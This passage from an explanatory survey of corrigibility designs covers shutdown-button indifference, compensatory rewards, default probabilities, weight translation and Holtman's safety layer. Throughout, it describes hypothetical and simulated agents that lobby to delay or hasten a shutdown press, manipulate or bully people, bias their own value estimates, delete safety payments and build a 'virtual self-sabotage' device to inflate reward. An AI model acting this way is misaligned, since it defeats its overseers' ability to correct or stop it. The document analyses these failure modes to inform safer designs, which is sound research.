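The first remedy gives less weight to objectives that assign higher scores. Pettigrew had made a similar suggestion for people, with less weight on future selves whose values are far from present ones. Goldstein borrows the idea of indifference to calculate how much less. If the new objective gives the 500 staples a score of X, and q is the weight on the present objective, the agent is indifferent when

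1,000 = q · 500 + (1 − q) · X, and so q = (X − 1,000) / (X − 500).

At 10 per staple, X is 5,000 and q is 8/9, or about 0.89. At 100 per staple, X is 50,000 and q is about 0.99. The new objective's weight falls as fast as its scores grow, so raising them further gains the agent nothing. In the appendix to the full paper, Goldstein proves a general version for choices that make one objective or the other more likely without guaranteeing it.

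These weights serve as a compensatory reward applied by multiplication. The agent loses 500 paperclips in the switch, and the weight shrinks the surplus score from the staples until it exactly covers that loss. Because the match must be exact, small errors in the weights matter. Goldstein gives the two weights to two digits, as 0.88 and 0.98. With 0.88 the switch is worth 1,040 instead of 1,000, and with 0.98 the more extreme switch is worth 1,490, which leaves the agent a considerable reason to bring it about.

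There are also cases where a payment can make the agent indifferent but a weight can't. If X is 800, no choice of q works, because no average of 500 and 800 reaches 1,000. A payment of E(u) − E(v) can either raise or lower the value of a switch.

### Penalising effort

In Goldstein's second remedy, the agent uses the average only for actions that take little effort, perhaps measured by the amount of computation they need. It judges actions above a threshold of effort by its present objective alone. Accepting an offer from the researchers takes little effort, so the agent also counts the new objective and accepts. A long campaign to manipulate them into making the offer takes a lot of effort, so the agent counts only the paperclips it would lose. People can then steer the agent by making the changes they want easy and other changes hard.

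This works only if people can ensure that unwanted changes take a lot of effort. Goldstein concedes that it won't stop an AI that can modify itself easily. He also worries about "low grade manipulation", meaning innocent-looking actions that take little effort and each make a better objective slightly more likely. He would combine the two remedies to limit what such actions can gain. A long scheme made up of low-effort steps raises a related difficulty, since the agent would judge each step by the average and the whole scheme by u. He suggests setting a threshold for each moment and comparing the effort of the whole scheme with the sum of the thresholds.

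### Is aggregation more general than indifference?

Goldstein's main argument for aggregation over indifference is that indifference requires designers to adjust the weights again for every new goal, while aggregation is built into the way the agent makes decisions and covers any change. He also argues that making an agent indifferent to shutdown is not enough, even if people can edit it freely once it is off. The agent might hide its utility function before the shutdown, people may need its reports while they are changing it, and switching off an AI that runs a hospital or an electrical grid could do too much harm.

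The criticism fits the shutdown design of Soares and colleagues, which has two fixed utility functions, but it fits compensatory rewards less well. The payment E(u) − E(v) applies to any pair of objectives with expected values that can be calculated, and Armstrong's 2019 formalism allows a new objective on every turn. Aggregation also becomes much less general once designers add the first remedy, because the right weight depends on the objective on offer and on what the agent could achieve by refusing it. If the paperclip agent finds a way to make 600 more paperclips instead of 500, keeping u is worth 1,100 while the switch is still worth 1,000 at a weight of 8/9, so the agent resists until somebody lowers the weight to about 0.87.

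## What if the payment follows how likely the change is?

Fixed weights ignore how likely the switch is. An obvious remedy is to use the probability of the switch as the weight:

T = (1 − p) · E(u) + p · E(v).

This level is close to E(u) when a press is unlikely and moves towards E(v) as a press becomes more likely. Whether it keeps the agent indifferent depends on which probability the designers use.

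Suppose they use the live probability, meaning the chance of a press after everything the agent has done to raise or lower it. The agent still gets the same total with or without a press. But that total is exactly what the plan would be worth without any payments, because on average the two payments cancel:

(1 − p) · [T − E(u)] + p · [T − E(v)] = T − T = 0.

These payments work like fairly priced insurance, which evens out good and bad luck without changing what the buyer can expect on average. The agent therefore still has its original reasons to interfere, as long as it acts before the designers read off p. In the running example, blocking the button raises the value of plan A from 9.2 to 10, and plan C is again worth 12 if the agent then presses the button itself.

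### A probability the agent cannot move

The incentive does not return if p is a *default probability*, p₀, which the designers fix regardless of what the agent does. The level is then a weighted average with a weight of 1 − p₀ on u, and changing the true chance of a press doesn't affect it. With p₀ = 0.1, plan C is worth 3.9 whether the agent presses the button, blocks it or leaves it alone.

| Default probability p₀ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
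|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 3 | A |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 3.9 | A |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 5.7 | B |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.5 | B |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 9.3 | C |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 | C |

Plan A is worth 10 − 8p₀, plan B is worth 9 − p₀ and plan C is worth 3 + 9p₀. The best plan therefore changes at p₀ = 1/7 and p₀ = 0.6, the same thresholds as for people who value a unit of each objective equally. The agent now chooses as they would, provided p₀ is the true chance of a press.

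Bob's choices improve too. His direct route is worth 80 − 10p₀ and the route close to both places is worth 79 + 16p₀, so he spends the extra minute on the second route whenever p₀ is above 1/26. An agent offered Taylor's bet of 1,000 against 1 accepts only if p₀ is below 1/1,001.

The change doesn't help with the robot at the concert. The robot is certain to move to the bar, so its p₀ is 1 and it still gives everybody a wristband.

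A default probability can also differ from the actual one. Suppose plan A alarms people so much that it raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent still uses 0.1, so it values the plan at 9.2 and carries it out. People can expect only 2.8 from plan A, while plan B, which alarms nobody, would have given them 8.9. An indifferent agent has to make this mistake, because avoiding plan A for provoking a press would mean steering the probability of the switch.

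### The value of asking

If the default never changes, Bob still has no reason to telephone Alice. If the designers let it change when the agent learns something, he has a small reason to call. At p₀ = 1/2, his better route is worth £87. If Alice told him what she was going to do, he could take the direct route for £80 or the other for £95, an average of £87.50. He would gain 50p on average, so he would spend up to half a minute on the call.

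An online post, *Learning values versus indifference*, explains the general relationship by comparing an indifferent agent with a *value learner*. A value learner treats u and v as rival hypotheses about what it ought to pursue, and p is the probability it assigns to v being right. The post plots the agent's expected value against p. In the running example, the curve follows the best plan in each row of the table above, starting at 10, falling to 8.4 at p = 0.6 and rising to 12. A straight line from 10 to 12 lies above the curve and shows what the agent would expect if it were about to learn the right objective. At p = 0.5 the line is at 11 and the curve is at 8.5, so learning the right objective is worth 2.5.

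The post proves that such a curve is convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose an agent with probability p is about to learn something that will move its probability either down to p₁ or up to p₂. The new probability must equal p on average, so the agent's expected value with the information is the height at p of the straight line between the curve's points at p₁ and p₂. Free information cannot make a good planner worse off in expectation, because the planner could ignore it. The line is therefore at least as high as the curve at p.

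Partial information can also be useful. Evidence that moves p from 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7 raises the average from 8.5 to 9. Evidence that moves it from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4 is worth nothing, because the agent chooses plan B in both cases. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related theorem about the value of information for agents that refine their values instead of their factual beliefs.

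The same graph shows why value learners manipulate people. Asking an honest question at p = 0.5 is worth 11 to the agent, but it would get 12 if it could make sure the answer was v. Under one-way compensation, the curve becomes a flat line at 10, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the answer or hearing it.

### Bringing both ends to one level

*Learning values versus indifference* considers a compromise in which a compensatory reward brings the two ends of the curve to the same height. The agent would then not prefer either answer, but the sag in the middle of the curve would still give it a reason to ask. The post's author thought the idea had many problems and couldn't get it to work.

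The running example shows some of them. If we subtract 2 from every score under v, both ends are at 10. At p = 0.5, plan B is then worth 7.5 and an answer is worth 10, so the agent asks and doesn't mind which answer it gets. But once it has committed to plan A, it expects 10 under u and 0 under v, so it has a strong preference about the answer. A commenter who had discussed the idea with Armstrong described the difficulty in similar terms, saying that the agent cares about its future expected utility, which depends on its history as well as on the decision problem it started with. Another suggestion in the comments was to rescale every objective so that its best expected result is 1 and its worst is 0. If the designers do this once, at the start, the agent loses its indifference in the same way.

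Repeating the correction after every step doesn't help either. If the designers always reset both ends to 10, all three plans would be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

Another problem is that an agent starting at p = 0.5 gains 2.5 from reaching either end of the curve, no matter how it gets there. Because the two ends are equal, it doesn't prefer one answer over the other, but it is still eager to get one. If bullying people into an answer is slightly easier than asking them honestly, it will bully them.

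A default probability p₀ that responds to evidence can avoid this. The agent's expected value can follow the curve as p₀ changes but stay constant as the live probability changes, so evidence about the switch is useful to the agent but influence over it is not. This works only if the designers can separate evidence from influence.

### Following the likelier objective

A cruder rule would set T to the expected value of whichever objective is more likely to apply, which is E(u) when p is below one half and E(v) when p is above it. This avoids mixing units of u with units of v. But the best plan then switches from A, with a value of 10, to C, with a value of 12, as p rises past one half.

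If p is the live probability, the jump gives the agent a reason to interfere. An agent facing a 49% chance of a press would give up almost 2 units to raise the chance to 51%, and people who are nearly undecided are also the easiest to sway. Under the proportional rule, the same increase changes the value of plan C by only 0.18, and B remains the best plan.

A default probability removes that incentive, but the agent still never picks plan B, although people would want it at every probability between 1/7 and 0.6. The rule can also make the agent avoid information. At p₀ = 0.51 it expects 12 from plan C. If it asked people what they intended, it would expect 0.49 · 10 + 0.51 · 12 = 11.02, so it would give up as much as 0.98 to avoid finding out. The proof of convexity doesn't apply to this agent, because it doesn't maximise an average over the objectives it may turn out to have.

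### Where a default probability comes from

The simplest default is a number that the designers set at the start and never revise. *All the indifference designs* lists this option and a second, in which observations can change the default but the agent's own actions cannot. The second is harder to define than it sounds, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. If the agent persuades people to press the button and then sees them walking to it, it has observed good evidence of a press, but its own actions produced that evidence.

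The agent may need to do very little persuading. Armstrong noted in his 2015 paper that it could question people when they were tired, or phrase its questions to suggest an answer. He also mentioned the trolley problem, in which people make very different judgements about two formally similar ways of sacrificing one person to save others. An agent that generalises from simple cases could ask about whichever version gets the answer it prefers.

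A default is safe if it is the probability of an unriggable event. To define "unriggable", Armstrong and O'Rourke give an event X an indicator, which assigns to each complete history the probability that X happened in it. X is unriggable if, after any incomplete history h, the indicator's expected value is the same for every policy the agent could follow from there. A distant coin toss meets this condition, but a button press usually doesn't, because the agent can talk to people and influence whether they press the button.

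They also show how to build an unriggable event out of one that the agent can rig. The designers choose a *default policy*, π₀, and define Y as the event that X would have happened if the agent had followed π₀ from the beginning. To find the probability of Y, they take each state s in which the world might have started, work out how likely X would be from there under π₀, and weight the results by how likely each starting state is, given what the agent has seen:

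P(Y | h) = sum over s of P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀).

The agent can learn about the starting state, which changes P(s | h), but it can't change the past or predictably shift its own beliefs about it. Its actual policy therefore doesn't affect the expected value.

Suppose people are equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied when the agent starts work. If it sat idle, satisfied people would press with probability 0.05 and dissatisfied people with probability 0.9, so the default is 0.475. The agent then overhears complaints that raise the probability of dissatisfaction to 0.8. The default rises to 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.73, and the agent prepares for v. A bribe to press doesn't change the default, because the agent learns nothing from it about how people felt at the start.

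Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to the robot at the concert, with a default policy of checking everybody's identification. The robot never has to follow this policy, which would be a poor way to run the door. Under it, people would get wristbands if and only if they were old enough, so P(Y | h) is the probability that the attendee is an adult. At the bar, the robot now gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not they have a wristband.

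Giving a wristband to a teenager no longer creates a customer. If the robot gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and serves those it believes to be adults, its expected reward is 1/6 per attendee. Giving everybody a wristband lowers this by 1/300, because the robot risks more penalties at the door and learns less from the human checks. The robot still serves some teenagers who look older than they are.

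Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the method gives people no actual control through X. If a manager cut the wristband off a drunken adult, the robot would keep serving that adult, who would have had a wristband under the default policy. A compensatory reward can avoid this by using Y only to set the reference level. The real button still determines whether the agent pursues u or v, and the hypothetical press determines only how much weight each objective has in T.

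Choosing π₀ is also hard. If the default policy is to sit idle, people have little reason to press, so p₀ stays low even when they are about to react to something the agent actually did. The agent that alarmed people with plan A would still make this mistake.

A default can also come from a pair of rare physical events, one that forces the button down and one that holds it up. According to the online post *translation counterfactual*, an agent that cares only about worlds where one of these events happens will weigh the two objectives in the fixed ratio of the events' probabilities. If the first event is one ninth as likely as the second, p₀ is 0.1. But Taylor's objection to the rare-failure design applies here too, because people may react badly to a button that doesn't respond to them.

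In the concert example, the rare event can be a random human check. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward the robot for serving an adult and penalise it for serving a minor, but only if a human checked that attendee. The robot can't choose who gets checked, so it again gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

### Is an unbiased default enough?

An unriggable event obeys a rule that Armstrong's 2015 paper calls *conservation of expected ethics*, which adapts a principle about beliefs. Someone who reasons well can expect new evidence to change their mind, but not in a particular direction, since they would then already have reason to change it. Likewise, no action by the agent should change the expected probability that a given objective is the right one. *Proper value learning through indifference*, another online post, presents indifference as a way to get the same result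 by compensating the agent in utility for each change.

Armstrong showed that the rule is not sufficient. Take the agent that is evenly split between baking cakes and causing deaths. One of these is easier, and the agent will find out which before it acts. It can then produce either three of the easy one or one of the hard one, so it expects a score of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that, if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard objective is the right one. The agent doesn't yet know which objective is hard, so asking leaves the probability of each at one half and satisfies the rule. But asking also lowers its expected score to 1, so the agent won't ask.

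The convex curve creates another loophole. At p₀ = 0.5, the agent could build a device that tosses a coin and presses the button on heads, which keeps the average probability at one half. If the default moves to 0 or 1 with the coin, the agent can choose plan A or plan C and expects 11 instead of 8.5. It gains as much as it would from an honest answer, without consulting anybody.

Armstrong responded by strengthening the rule so that it holds given any fact. For example, if cakes turn out to be easy, the agent's action must not affect how likely cakes are to be right. He warned that this rule might be too strong to be useful and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. He also thought it could be wise to give a young agent an extra desire to learn its values, even though that would break the symmetry. Such an agent might avoid a person whose views it expected to undo something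 it had already learned.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar but more intuitive requirement, *uninfluenceability*, under which learning an objective must amount to learning background facts about the environment. The default-policy counterfactual meets this requirement. Tossing the agent's coin gives no information about what people would have done under π₀, so it doesn't change the default.

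The post also reports that when an agent can manipulate its own learning, its best policy sometimes sacrifices reward, with certainty, under every objective it might have. For an invented example, suppose the agent has finished its work, which is worth 10 under u and 2 under v, and people are about to tell it that v applies. Preventing them costs 1 under either objective. The agent scores 2 if it lets them tell it and 9 under u if it prevents them. It therefore prevents them, although this lowers the result from 10 to 9 under u and from 2 to 1 under v.

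One commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* thought the whole problem came from treating people's words as the truth about values instead of as evidence. An agent with a good causal model would know that a button press can have several causes, including the agent itself, and would learn nothing about morality from its own presses. The commenter conceded that nobody knows how to write down such a model. The default-policy counterfactual needs a smaller model that predicts only what people would have done under a single alternative policy, though even that is hard if the policy covers months of work.

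### Translating the weights back

*All the indifference designs* favours a method that changes the weights of the objectives instead of paying the agent. Suppose the default probability of a press is p before an action and pₐ after it. Without a correction, the expected weights after the action would be 1 − pₐ on u and pₐ on v. *Weight translation* adjusts the weights so that their expected values return to 1 − p and p.

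In the example in *translation counterfactual*, the probability of a press starts at p = 1/2, and the agent does something that raises it to 3/4. If someone presses the button, the agent pursues v with probability 2/3 and keeps u with probability 1/3. If nobody does, it keeps u. Its overall chance of pursuing v is 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2, the same as before the action, so it gains nothing by manipulating people. Unlike an agent that plans for a rare failure of the button, it has accurate beliefs about what will happen.

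The correction is an average over everything the agent might observe next. If w is the weight on v before the action, and w′(o) is its weight after observation o, the requirement is

sum over o of P(o | action) · w′(o) = w.

An observation can therefore change the weight a lot, but an action cannot change the agent's expected weight. One way to meet this requirement is a *simple translation*, which shifts the weight by the same amount after every observation. In the example, the action raised the expected weight on v by 1/4, so the shift is −1/4. Another is a *mean translation*, which can use different shifts after different observations as long as the action leaves the expected weight unchanged.

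| | People press (probability 3/4) | Nobody presses (probability 1/4) | Average weight on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | v | u | 3/4 |
| Mean translation | 2/3 v, 1/3 u | u | 1/2 |
| Simple translation | 3/4 v + 1/4 u | 5/4 u − 1/4 v | 1/2 |

The simple translation gives v a negative weight if nobody presses, so the weights can't be probabilities. The designers can treat them as extra rewards instead, but *All the indifference designs* warns that this may produce unusual mixtures. The agent in the last row would give up 1 unit of u to destroy more than 5 units of v. Someone who didn't press the button because they were happy with u probably didn't want the agent to work against v. The survey therefore favors weights that are probabilities, with a simple translation when the shift is small enough to keep them between 0 and 1 and a mean translation otherwise. No shift after a decisive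 press is small enough, because the weights have already reached 0 and 1.

The mean translation also has a drawback. In a quarter of all cases, people press the button and the agent carries on with u. They lose part of their control because the agent interfered, and they lose more the more it interfered. If the agent's action raised the chance of a press from 0.1 to 1, it would obey the press only one time in ten. That might be tolerable if v were a different kind of housework, but it would be alarming if the button were an emergency stop, and the agent might ignore a press that it had provoked by behaving badly.

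A compensatory reward with the same default doesn't weaken the button, because the agent switches to v every time and receives T − E(v). But the designers must estimate E(u) and E(v) for both outcomes, while weight translation requires only the probabilities.

### A penalty for moving the probability

Designers can also leave the agent's objectives alone and subtract reward for large shifts in the odds from p to pₐ. *All the indifference designs* calls this a *bias penalty*. The simplest version would subtract λ · |pₐ − p|, where λ is a number the designers choose.

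Suppose the agent in the running example gets no other payment, and p is 0.1. Blocking the button under plan A gains 0.8 and moves the probability by 0.1, so λ has to exceed 8 to deter it. If the agent instead follows plan C and presses the button itself, it gains 2.8 over following plan A and leaving the button alone. This moves the probability by 0.9, so a λ of about 3.1 is enough to deter it. In general, λ has to exceed the gap between E(u) and E(v) for the plan the agent is following, and the designers may not know how large that gap will become.

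They could choose a very high λ to be safe, but almost everything an agent does affects what people will do. At λ = 100, plan A would lose a full unit for raising the chance of a press by one percentage point, and the agent would abandon it for a plan B that left the chance unchanged.

A penalised agent is also not indifferent, because it has a reason to keep the probability at its default. If its work worries people and the chance of a press rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent can avoid the penalty by reassuring them, truthfully or not, until the chance falls back to 0.1.

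## Will the agent preserve the payment scheme and estimate values truthfully?

All of these payments depend on the agent's own estimates of E(u) and E(v), and an agent that calculates its own compensation can also change its method of calculation. *Double indifference is better indifference* points out that an agent expecting a switch gains by adopting a new estimator (a method of forming expectations) that gives a high E(u) and a low E(v). This increases its payment even though nothing in the world has improved.

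The agent won't make its estimates useless, since it will need them for later decisions. But any real estimator is an approximation, so the agent may have good reasons to revise it, and it can bias the estimates when it does.

### Profiting from a bad estimate

*Example of double indifference*, a follow-up post, shows the problem with a coin toss. Objective u is worth 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and v is the reverse. People will switch the agent from u to v before the toss. The agent starts with an estimator, here called Fair, that gives heads a probability of 1/2. Before the switch, it can replace Fair with Heads, which gives heads a probability of 1.

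If the agent keeps Fair, E(u) and E(v) are both 0.5, so the payment is zero and the agent expects 0.5 from v. If it adopts Heads, the payment will be 1 − 0 = 1. The agent still uses Fair when it makes this choice, so it expects 0.5 from v whichever estimator it picks. Adopting Heads is therefore worth 1.5, so the agent adopts an estimator it considers wrong. If no switch were coming, it would expect 0.5 either way and have no reason to change.

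A bad estimator leads to bad decisions, but this does not always deter the agent from adopting one. The post tests this by adding a bet on tails that the agent can accept after the switch. Suppose the bet costs 0.25 and pays 1. An agent using Fair accepts it and expects to gain 0.25, while an agent using Heads refuses. Keeping Fair is now worth 0.75, still only half of what the agent expects from adopting Heads.

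### A second payment

The designers could make the agent indifferent to every effect of changing its estimator, but it would then have no reason to adopt a more accurate one. The proposed solution, *double indifference*, cancels only the effect on the first payment. When the agent changes estimators, it receives a second payment:

(first payment as the old estimator would calculate it) − (first payment as the new estimator will calculate it).

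The old estimator forecasts both terms. For the change from Fair to Heads, the second payment is 0 − 1 = −1. Adopting Heads is then worth 0.5, less than the 0.75 from keeping Fair.

The scheme should also let the agent improve its estimates. Suppose a third estimator, Sharp, predicts tails whenever the coin will land tails, but on one toss in ten it predicts tails when the coin will land heads. It therefore predicts tails 60% of the time and heads 40%. Fair makes all the forecasts in this table, and the figures for the bet and for Sharp are invented.

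| Estimator adopted | Expected v, including the bet | First payment | Total with the first payment only | Second payment | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Heads | 0.50 | +1 | 1.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Sharp | 0.85 | −0.2 | 0.65 | +0.2 | 0.85 |

With only the first payment, the agent ranks the estimators almost backwards. It prefers Heads, and it would rather keep Fair than adopt Sharp, whose mistakes happen to lower the payment. With both payments, it adopts Sharp. The totals in the last column also equal the agent's expected value of u if no switch were coming, so the second payment restores the usual reference level.

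The agent can still exploit this version. If it starts with Sharp and briefly adopts Fair, it will want to change back before the bet, and it then collects a second payment of 0.2 for returning to where it started. The post closes this loophole by subtracting from each second payment all later second payments the agent expects. This definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because each payment depends only on later ones. One commenter wondered whether a third layer might be necessary when estimators disagree about one another, and the post's author replied that the construction doesn't assume they agree.

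### When the first payment is enough

The agent doesn't need a second payment if its estimators are *sequentially unbiased*. Write E₁ for the present estimator and E₂ for any later one. The condition is that, for every quantity X,

E₁(E₂(X)) = E₁(X).

The agent may expect the later estimator to give a different figure, but it must not expect the figure to be higher or lower on average. Heads fails this test because Fair estimates the chance of heads at 0.5, and Heads will predictably estimate it at 1. Sharp also fails because its estimates will average 0.4. An estimator that always predicted the coin correctly would pass. It would raise the first payment by 1 half the time and lower it by 1 the other half, so the agent would adopt it only for its accuracy.

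*Double indifference is better indifference* proves that the condition is sufficient by working backwards. At the last change of estimator before the switch, the old and new estimators give the same first payment on average, so the second payment is zero. The change before that has no later second payments to subtract, so its second payment is also zero, and the same argument applies to every earlier change. The proof leaves some convergence questions open, but these don't arise if the objectives are bounded and the number of possible changes is finite.

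An agent that revises its estimates only by learning from evidence meets the condition, for the same reason that an unbiased learner of values cannot expect its values to move in a particular direction. The condition may fail if the agent rewrites its own estimator. The designers then need the second payment, which requires the old estimator to predict the new one's estimates for every future switch.

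Symmetric compensation reduces the incentive to distort estimates but doesn't always remove it. If the reference level uses a default probability p₀, inflating E(u) − E(v) by one unit raises the payment after a switch by 1 − p₀ and lowers the payment without one by p₀. If the true chance of a switch is p, the average gain is

p · (1 − p₀) − (1 − p) · p₀ = p − p₀.

Under one-way compensation p₀ is zero, so the agent gains p for each unit. If the default equals the true chance, the agent gains nothing on average. If the switch is more likely than the default, the agent again profits from overstating u and understating v. If the switch is less likely, it profits from understating u and overstating v.

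### Deleting the payment

The agent might also remove the payment from its code. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their corrective reward is unstable in this way, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. This is because they subtract the v that the agent's actual policy will achieve, whatever that policy turns out to be. Under plan A in the running example, the agent's score is 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. If a change to its code will leave it achieving no v, the score is still 0 + 10 − 0 = 10.

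This is true only of changes made too late to affect the agent's work for u. If the agent deleted the payment before choosing a plan, it would then choose plan C to pursue v, and plan C is worth only 3 under its present reward function. So the agent has a reason to keep the payment while it is still choosing. Once it has settled on a plan, nothing deters it from deleting the payment, and it might do so just to save a little memory.

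Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected v, where ε is a small positive number. A plan is then worth E(u) + ε · E(v), so the agent keeps a slight interest in what happens after the transition. With ε = 0.01, the plans are worth 10.02, 9.08 and 3.12. The agent still chooses plan A, as it does for any ε below one sixth, but losing its ability to pursue v would now reduce the plan's value by 0.02, so it would give up as much as 0.02 of u to prevent that. The adjustment protects only the agent's pursuit of v, since the agent still loses nothing if the payment alone is deleted at the last moment.

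Armstrong and O'Rourke expect the agent to keep behaving as intended if ε is small enough. But in their concert example ε has to be very small, below about 0.003, because the payment has to cancel more than about 99.7% of the bar reward.

If people can choose whether to press a button, the adjustment also stops the agent from being indifferent to their choice. Plan A is worth 10 if the button isn't pressed and 10.02 if it is, so the agent has a small incentive to press the button itself. A larger ε protects v better but increases that incentive proportionally.

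### A safety layer for a car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman set out to solve the preservation problem while keeping indifference. He describes the scheme as a safety layer for any utility-maximising agent, and he tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 under u and −2 under v, and an electric car is worth 1 under both. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step.

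The simulated agent plans with an exact copy of the simulation, so it is as capable as possible. Without the layer, it lobbies to delay the press. When each lobbying action delays the press by one and a half steps or more, people never press during the factory's 25-step life. Changing the value of an electric car after the press stops the lobbying only if the value is exactly right. The agent doesn't lobby when the value is 2, but it lobbies for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5.

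The layer changes the reward at three stages:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the press | u + g |
| In the step when the button has just gone down | v + f |
| Afterwards | v |

Here f is the usual one-way compensatory reward, except that its two terms describe hypothetical agents, one pursuing u and one pursuing v. The term g, described below, is a penalty that protects the agent's equipment. With f alone, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and then built electric cars. It did so at every level of lobbying power tested, from 0.2 to 5 steps per action. It also planned as though the press would never come. In one run it spent its last step before the press building a faster petrol line that it never used.

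### Putting the reward function inside the world

In most models, the reward function is outside the world and nothing can change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman calls such agents "Platonic". In his own model, the state of the world includes the reward function stored in the agent, so the agent, people or an accident can change it. The agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, but predicts its later actions from whatever function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues showed that this kind of agent has a reason to preserve its goals.

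Holtman proves two exact results about this agent. Before the press, it does what an agent with the reward u + g would do. After the press, it does what an agent with the reward v would do. The proofs hold in any universe that meets three conditions:

- Agents with these reward functions always have a best action that leaves their reward function unchanged. The agent breaks ties in favour of such actions.
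- A reward function gives the same score to the same events, whichever agent is using it.
- The rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever of the reward functions the agent contains.

The first condition assumes most of what the designers want to know. These proofs show that the agent behaves as intended if it keeps the scheme, so Holtman needs a separate argument to show that the agent wants to keep it.

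That argument compares two actions that are identical except that one damages the part of the reward function that contains v. Suppose the agent is following plan A, and the damage would reduce the v it achieves after a press from 2 to 0. Holtman's f still subtracts 2, because it subtracts what an agent with an *intact* v would achieve in the same situation. The damaged agent's value after a press is therefore 0 + 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 10 for the undamaged agent. If the chance of a press is 0.1, the damage lowers the agent's expected value by 0.2, so the agent has a reason to avoid the damage.

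In the simulations, the agent protected its reward function only from changes that would affect its behaviour. It was indifferent to raising the value of an electric car before the press from 1 to 1.5, because petrol cars would still have been worth more, but it refused to raise it to 2 or above. It was also indifferent to raising the value of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, but it refused to raise it to 1, which would have made petrol cars as good as electric ones.

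### Do the two claims contradict each other?

Soares and colleagues proved that an agent under one-way compensation will not give up any value to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of that result to their Platonic model, in which an agent cannot lose its reward function. The other part of the explanation is that their compensation subtracts the v that the agent will actually achieve after a press, so any damage to v also lowers the subtracted term. Holtman's compensation keeps the subtracted term fixed if the damage is to the agent's own code, but not if it is to the rest of the world. The table gives the value of plan A after a press if the damage reduces the achieved v from 2 to 0.

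| What the payment subtracts | No damage | Damage to the agent's code for v | Damage to equipment needed for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The v that the agent will achieve | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The v that an intact agent would achieve in the same world | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Both claims are therefore correct, but they concern different kinds of damage. The heavy machinery in Soares and colleagues' example is part of the world, and keeping v intact would not make the agent any better at stopping it. Holtman's f gives the agent no reason to make the machinery safe.

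His simulations confirm this. In one, a process was going to disable the production of electric cars at step 10 unless the agent stopped it at step 3, which would have meant building one fewer car. An agent with f alone didn't stop the process, and built nothing after step 10. In another, the agent was indifferent between putting a second petrol line under the control of a subagent that obeyed stop signals and, at the same price, one that ignored them.

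The term g deals with these cases. It subtracts 10,000 in any step where an agent pursuing v would expect to achieve less than a set minimum, which was 5 in the simulations. With g added, the agent gave up the one car to protect its electric production, and it chose the subagent that would stop. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press, so it creates no reason to lobby. Holtman also tried reducing f to 90% of its full value, similar in spirit to Armstrong and O'Rourke's adjustment. The agent then chose the subagent that would stop, but it also started lobbying for a later press.

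With the same minimum of 5, the agent in the running example would reject plan A, which leaves only 2 for v, and choose plan B. The penalty gets the agent to prepare for v without averaging the two objectives. However, the agent gives no weight to v above the minimum, so it would choose a plan that achieved 9.01 of u and exactly 5 of v over plan B. The designers also have to choose the minimum in advance, and the agent no longer acts purely for u before the press.

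### What the layer leaves unprotected

Holtman's agent has a reason to preserve its switching code but not the button itself. One simulation varied how pressing or disabling the button affected the number of cars the agent built in that step. The agent left the button alone if either action lowered production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%.

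Holtman proposes making interference difficult. For instance, people could run a remote centre that regularly sends the agent signed permission to keep pursuing u, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. The program that checks the messages would be part of the agent's core, which it has a reason to protect. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. The design relies on the agent always losing more from those attacks than it could gain.

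Subagents that work on only part of a task are another gap. A production line that makes engines for petrol cars produces no finished cars, so v doesn't penalise it for running after a button press, and g gives the agent no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, because they will be unsure what they will need later. This is plausible but unproven. He claims that his agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements and a sixth about preserving equipment. The exact proofs cover the agent's conduct before and after the press. His claims about the button and subagents also depend on physical precautions and on his expectation that agents will prefer subagents they can redirect.

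### Sabotaging an agent that doesn't exist

The comparison with an intact agent gives the agent a new way to inflate the payment. Holtman found this when he couldn't complete a proof without assuming that the world reacts in the same way to every reward function. Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects its core and halts electric car production if it finds the reward function v there. The real agent never triggers the device, because its core contains the complete layered function even after a press. But the payment subtracts what an agent containing v would achieve, and the device would lower that amount by halting that agent's production.

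Under plan A, the hypothetical agent would then achieve 0 while the real one still achieved 2. The payment would be 10 − 0 = 10, and a press would be worth 12. In the simulations, the agent built the device whenever it had the chance, then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra reward sooner. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*. It differs from adopting a biased estimator because the agent still estimates E(v) accurately, but has changed the world so that the accurate value is low.

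Shielding the core would stop such a device from reading it, but an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might still believe the device worked and so find it worth building. Holtman's better solution is to give the hypothetical agents exactly the same stored reward function as the real agent, but have them act as if only u or only v were in force. The device then has no difference to detect. The proofs for this version require only that the agents preserve their reward function.

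### Weasels, cats and blackmail

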